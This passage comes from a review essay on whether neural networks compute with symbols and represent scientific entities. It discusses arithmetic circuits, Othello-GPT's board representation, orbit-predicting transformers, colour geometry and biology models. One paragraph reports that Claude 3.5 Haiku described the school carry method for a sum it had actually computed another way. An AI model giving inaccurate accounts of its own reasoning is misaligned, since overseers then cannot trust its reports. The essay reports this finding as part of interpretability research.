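| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With 113 numbers, a single slow rotation would score the correct answer 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight rotation speeds. Other training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums.

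Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by removing particular speeds from the calculation. They also found that the network switched gradually from memorising to calculating, although the change looked sudden. The network built up the rotation method while still relying on memorised answers, and only later lost those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method.

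The point for 3 meets the symbol criteria fairly well. It stands for one number, and it is the same whatever the network adds to it. But unlike a mark on a Turing machine's tape, it can't be given just any meaning, because the circle works only if moving round it resembles counting. Shuffling the numbers round the circle would make the same formulas give wrong sums. The network's addition is more like moving a clock hand forward than rewriting marks.

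Multiplication turns out to work in a similar way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer can reduce multiplication to addition by arranging the numbers in a different order. For example, doubling repeatedly from 1 and keeping only the remainder after division by 5 gives 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1 again. These four numbers can be placed in that order around a circle, a quarter-turn apart. Since 3 is three quarter-turns from 1, multiplying 3 by 3 means adding three quarter-turns to three quarter-turns. The total is one and a half turns, which ends at 4, the remainder when 9 is divided by 5. Researchers at first thought that multiplication needed a messier method because they had described it with the rotations that suit addition. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito had taken the difficulty of decomposing networks as a reason to doubt that they compute with symbols. This network seemed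 hard to decompose but used a simple procedure, though not a symbolic one.

### Arithmetic by many rough rules

Large language models seldom do ordinary arithmetic so neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classify it partly by its response to results between 4 and 6.

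Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron responds when the answer should be in the 80s, another when it should end in 5, and a third when it should be between 78 and 86. If each adds one point to every answer that fits, 85 gets three points and no other number gets more than two, so the model can find the answer without any single neuron calculating the sum.

Each of these is an if-then rule, but it works on a whole pattern at once. The method children learn in school works one column at a time and carries any remainder, so it handles numbers of any length. A collection of heuristics covers only the patterns for which the model has learned a heuristic.

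Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model roughly estimates the total, and it also has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The same feature was also active when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so it is reusable. But it represents the pair of digits as a unit, as a McCulloch-Pitts neuron represents a whole proposition, and has no separate parts for 6 and 9 that the network could rearrange.

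When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, a symbolic procedure it had not used. Newell and Simon had relied on people's reports of their own thinking as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. The model's inaccurate report shows that such reports can prove little, at least for language models.

### The three answers again

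McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's answer to the dispute of the 1980s, that networks contain approximate symbols. They reject both the view that networks don't use symbols and the view that networks implement a symbol system exactly. One of their reasons is that their edits to GPT-OSS often succeeded, but not always. This is weak evidence for approximate symbols, because some of the failures may come from the fitted equation rather than the model.

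McCoy and colleagues' other reason comes from the full stop at the end of a sentence, where a language model's activations contain much of the sentence before it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from these activations. It reconstructed 71 per cent of the sentences exactly from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96 per cent from the equation's version of those activations. They conclude that GPT-OSS has an imperfect symbolic structure and that the equation removes the imperfections. But the equation receives the words of the sentence, so it can restore information that the model's activations had partly lost, and exact symbols with some noise added might give the same result.

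Yang and colleagues found a trace of particular words in the model's codes, which is better evidence for approximate symbols because it suggests which mistakes to expect. A model with such codes should do worse when the words have misleading associations, whereas random noise should affect all words alike.

The best answer depends largely on the task. Exact implementation fits small networks that handle interchangeable items, such as letters in a list, and that were trained on data varied enough to make shortcuts fail. A symbolic description predicts almost all of these networks' outputs, but they are trained only for this task, so codes that carry extra information would help them little. Approximate symbols fit large language models when the input has an explicit structure, as in Python code, grammar exercises or a list of who lives where.

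The view that networks contain no symbols fits tasks whose items have useful relations of their own, as numbers do, or for which rough rules are good enough. It fits Li and Webb's networks when each token always had the same role, and it may partly fit GPT-OSS when it does arithmetic. The equation reproduced GPT-OSS's arithmetic answers and the edits mostly worked, but arithmetic was the only task on which the equation did no better than guessing for new combinations. This may be because the model has separate ways of handling particular numbers in particular positions, as Nikankin's heuristics would suggest, although those were found in other models.

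A brain might also use symbols for some tasks and not for others. McCoy and colleagues think brains may bind words to roles in the way their equation describes, but they make no strong claim until someone looks for this structure in recordings of brain activity, which they suggest doing with DISCOVER.

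## Whether networks represent the entities of science (2021–2026)

According to the symbol claim, the symbols stand for the entities of natural science, such as wavelengths and forces. Neither a code for the first word in a pattern nor a feature for a bridge meets this condition. To test whether a network meets it, researchers need a domain where they already know what produces the data. They can then check whether the network has recovered the scientist's description or a different one that predicts just as well.

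### Colour words and perceived colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared how language models represent colour words with how people see colours (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021). They used a survey in which 51 people had each named 330 colour samples, and placed the samples in CIELAB, a colour space whose coordinates are lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. Distances in this space roughly match how different the colours look. They then recorded the activations that the 18 most common colour words produced in BERT and two similar models, all trained only on text.

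In one comparison, the researchers ranked all pairs of colour words by similarity, once by the activations and once by CIELAB. With standard sentences such as "the skirt is red", the best layer of BERT had a rank correlation of 0.24, which means that the two rankings agreed on about 62 per cent of comparisons between pairs. This modest match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In another comparison, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the CIELAB coordinates. For BERT, it explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. But simple counts of which words occur near each colour word did almost as well, at 70 to 72 points, so much of the structure is already in the statistics of text.

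Later studies found both more and less agreement. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours are, and the ratings reproduced the colour wheel. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) reports that the match holds for plain one-word colour names but is considerably weaker for subjective or abstract descriptions.

Matching perceived colour is different from matching wavelength. A colour wheel joins violet back to red through purple, whereas wavelengths form a line from violet, near 400 nanometres, to red, near 700. Purple and pink have no wavelength of their own, because people see them only in light that mixes several wavelengths.

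Abdou and colleagues didn't compare the models with wavelengths, but one of their results suggests that BERT doesn't arrange colours by wavelength. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of violet include purple, lavender, pink and orange, and aqua is among the colours furthest away. By wavelength, aqua (about 490 nanometres) is much closer to violet than orange (about 600) is.

These models therefore seem to have picked up the structure of human colour vision from what people write. Neuro-representationalists hold that perceived colours belong to the brain's model and not to the world, so on their view the language models have learned part of that model instead of the radiation that causes people to see colours. A language model can usually also state the wavelength of red light, because physics textbooks give it, but this separate knowledge doesn't explain how the model arranges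 colour words.

### A board inferred from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves means following the whole game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20 per cent. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as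 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but about 26 per cent on an untrained one. Training had therefore produced a representation of the board, apparently a nonlinear one.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, raised the accuracy of a linear probe on Othello-GPT to as much as 99.6 per cent by labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Othello-GPT has to suggest moves for both players in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that legal moves depend only on where each player's discs are, not on their colour.

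These categories can explain the earlier failure. Suppose one number in the network is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if the product of the two numbers is 1, but a linear probe can't multiply them. It can still find the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. A probe that found all of them and got half the disc colours right by chance would score about 75 per cent, almost exactly what the linear probe for black and white scored.

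The network also uses this code. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, fell from 2.7 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had obtained a similar result with a more complicated method, even for boards that can't occur in legal play.

Othello-GPT's internal board explains only part of its behavior. Late in the game, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network then also relies on simpler cues, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Changing the internal board at this stage still changed the network's predictions.

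Othello-GPT has a world state that it uses and can get wrong, but it represents whether a disc is "mine", where someone watching the game would see black or white. Whether a disc is "mine" changes every turn, even if nobody touches it. Like the macaques' codes, which stood for the monkeys' own strokes, this code suits what the network has to do. An onlooker can translate it into black and white by keeping track of whose turn it is.

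### Re-testing the board

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) were less impressed, because in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* they tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples to new cases in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, recorded the labels it gave to other sequences of moves, and repeated this with new labels 100 times. A network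 that generalises by board should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

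Both results can be true. The probes show that the board is in the activations, and the labelling test shows that a network doesn't necessarily use it when learning a new task. But the labelling test used only 210 ten-move openings, all made from the same moves in different orders. Training on Othello also raised the transformer's accuracy on another task that depends on the board, judging which colour had more discs, from 75 to 96 per cent.

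### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force.

A small example shows that it doesn't need to. A planet circles its sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the planet's acceleration 1 as well. An astronomer notes its position every 0.2 units of time. The previous position was (0.980, −0.199), and the current one is (1, 0).

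- *Newton's method.* Without a force, the planet would repeat its last step and reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the sun, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199).
- *Kepler's method.* Fit an ellipse (here a circle) to all the earlier positions and continue along it. The answer is again (0.980, 0.199).

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems extremely well. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed still.

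They then trained the network further on a few true values of the force and had it predict the rest. For the planets of our solar system, they trained it on 1 per cent of the force vectors, and it predicted the others poorly. For a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the predicted forces. Here *r* is the distance, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses.

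| Predictions | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple program that copied the force from the most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law from this program's predictions all five times.

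Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, or "galaxy" as they call it. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and the network had no information about which sample a point belonged to. The formulas more likely differ because no simple law fits the network's predictions, so the search fitted the noise in each sample. That still counts against the network having learned Newton's law, but it isn't evidence that the network learned five other laws.

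Another difficulty is that the force on a planet depends on its mass, which can't be inferred from positions alone if the planet is much lighter than its sun. A pebble in the Earth's place would follow the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the sizes and timing of the two orbits, but the search still found the wrong law, *m*₁/*e*^*r*. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that they didn't depend on mass. The unknown masses can therefore explain only part of the failure.

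The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the name "foundation model" for this network, because the term normally means a large, general-purpose model trained on a lot of data. Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying it was a force. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. This was a small test of models from mid-2025, and all three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked.

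### Kepler's network and Newton's network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from data which intervals were close together. A linear probe of its word vectors recovered the coordinates only roughly, explaining 86 per cent of the variance. Without accurate positions, it is hard to calculate distances, and harder still to calculate a force that depends on them.

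Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small mistakes wouldn't build up. Then they varied how many earlier positions a network could use.

| What a linear probe reads | Network with 100 positions | Network with 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 90% of variance | about 99.9% |
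| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 99.8% | about 90% |

The network given 100 positions resembled Kepler's model of orbits, and the one given two resembled Newton's. The first also made better long-range predictions, because using many points averages out the noise. So training a network only to predict does not favor learning the force when the network has a long record to work from.

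Liu and colleagues see short memory as a general assumption about nature, but they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two. The probe result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the worked example, the pull of gravity is the new position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, so a linear probe could compute the force from any activations that contain all three positions accurately, even if the network never used the force as such. Liu and colleagues didn't change the force inside the network to see whether the planet would turn, and they didn't repeat the test on new tasks.

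Kepler's network did find something scientific. The long axis of an ellipse is a real property of an orbit, and astronomers still use it. But the network lacked a precise representation of the force, which explains the ellipse and also applies to falling apples.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Culcu notes that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different architectures should converge on the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks improve, their representations are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues think of pictures and texts as different shadows of one world.

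Huh and colleagues measured the similarity between two networks by comparing neighbours. For example, a vision network's activations for a photograph of a cat might be closest to those for a dog and a fox, while a language model's activations for the photograph's caption might be closest to those for captions about a dog and a sofa. The two networks share one neighbour out of two, so the score is 0.5. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours among about a thousand captioned pictures and averaged the scores. This method needs no translation between the two networks, because it compares only which items are close together.

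Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision networks more closely. But the highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

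They also offered a mathematical reason for convergence. Certain learning methods lead a network to give two things similar representations if they occur together more often than by chance. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, things would occur together equally often in both media, and the ideal representations would be the same. Real texts and pictures don't correspond this closely. For example, people are more likely to mention a sheep's color if it is black than if it is white.

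Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence between language and vision. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise just because networks are larger. After they corrected for this, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but networks still placed the same items close together. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that even this similarity fell sharply when they used millions of items instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, a cat's neighbours may be any other animals, but in a large one, networks match only if they place the same cats close together. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models didn't continue the trend of becoming more similar to vision networks.

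The evidence for convergence is better within a single field. Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins. The representations were highly similar across quite different kinds of input, and models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they improved. But for structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models' representations contained little information.

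Even complete convergence wouldn't show that networks represent the entities of science, as colour illustrates. Huh and colleagues found that the colours of neighbouring pixels in photographs and the colour words in texts both produce a layout of colours similar to the one humans perceive. They present this as convergence, but the networks converge on perceived colour, not on wavelength. Engineers design cameras to record what the human eye can distinguish, and people write about what they see, so human vision shapes both sources. Networks trained on such data may agree because of how humans see, rather than because they learn from the same world.

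### Features for genes and proteins

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says there seems to be a long way to go even for basic mechanics. Results from biology are more encouraging. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM-2, a language model from Meta, learned to fill in missing ones without any information about what the proteins do. Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2 and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record the known parts of proteins. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts, such as the places where a protein binds another molecule. These features covered up to 143 concepts, while single units covered at most 15.

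Simon and Zou also tested a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Its features responded to particular amino acids but didn't match any of the more complex concepts. This control matters because sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in random language models.

Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on trillions of letters of DNA to predict the next letter in a sequence. Some of its features correspond to the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Another is active both on viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence against later infections.

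Binding sites and gene boundaries are entities that biologists posit, and the models were given no labels for them. The models' matches to these entities are the best evidence so far that networks represent scientific entities, though not that they do so with symbols. However, biologists often annotate a protein because its sequence resembles that of a known one, so a match may mean only that the model and the biologists' software found the same pattern. Most of the evidence is also correlational, with few interventions.

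The success also has limits. ESM-2 can predict which amino acids touch each other once the chain has folded. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it does so by storing which short stretches of sequence tend to evolve together, rather than anything like the physics of folding. Kepler's network similarly predicted orbits from their shape. A gene boundary affects which DNA letters come next, so representing it helps a model predict them. But the forces that fold a protein affect its sequence only through evolution, and a model can learn the resulting patterns without learning the forces.

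### Prediction, world state and scientific entities

A network may predict well, encode the state of the world, or represent the entities scientists use, and each claim needs different evidence. Accuracy on new cases shows only that the network predicts well. To show that it encodes the world state, researchers have to read that state from the activations and show that changing it there changes the output as expected, as they did with Othello-GPT. To show that it represents the scientists' entities, they also have to show that it divides the world as scientists do, rather than in some other way that serves the task equally well.

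Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic's reason for not moving too quickly from the first finding to the others. Any network that efficiently predicts data from a complex process will contain quantities that correlate with the real variables in that process. Finding such a quantity is therefore expected, and doesn't show that the network's state is about the variable. In Liu and colleagues' work, a probe explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the force even in the network that resembled Kepler, which shows how misleading a correlation can be.

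Vafa and colleagues' approach is useful for the third finding because scientific entities are supposed to explain more than the problem that led scientists to posit them. Newton's gravitational force, for example, explains tides as well as orbits. A network that had learned this force should need very few examples to learn about tides, whereas one that had learned only that orbits are ellipses would have to learn about tides from scratch.

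The third finding is impossible for wavelength when networks are trained on the usual data, which are camera pictures. A camera, like the retina, can respond in the same way to different mixtures of wavelengths, so no network can recover the mixture from the pictures. A fairer test would use readings from a spectrometer, which measures how much light arrives at each wavelength.
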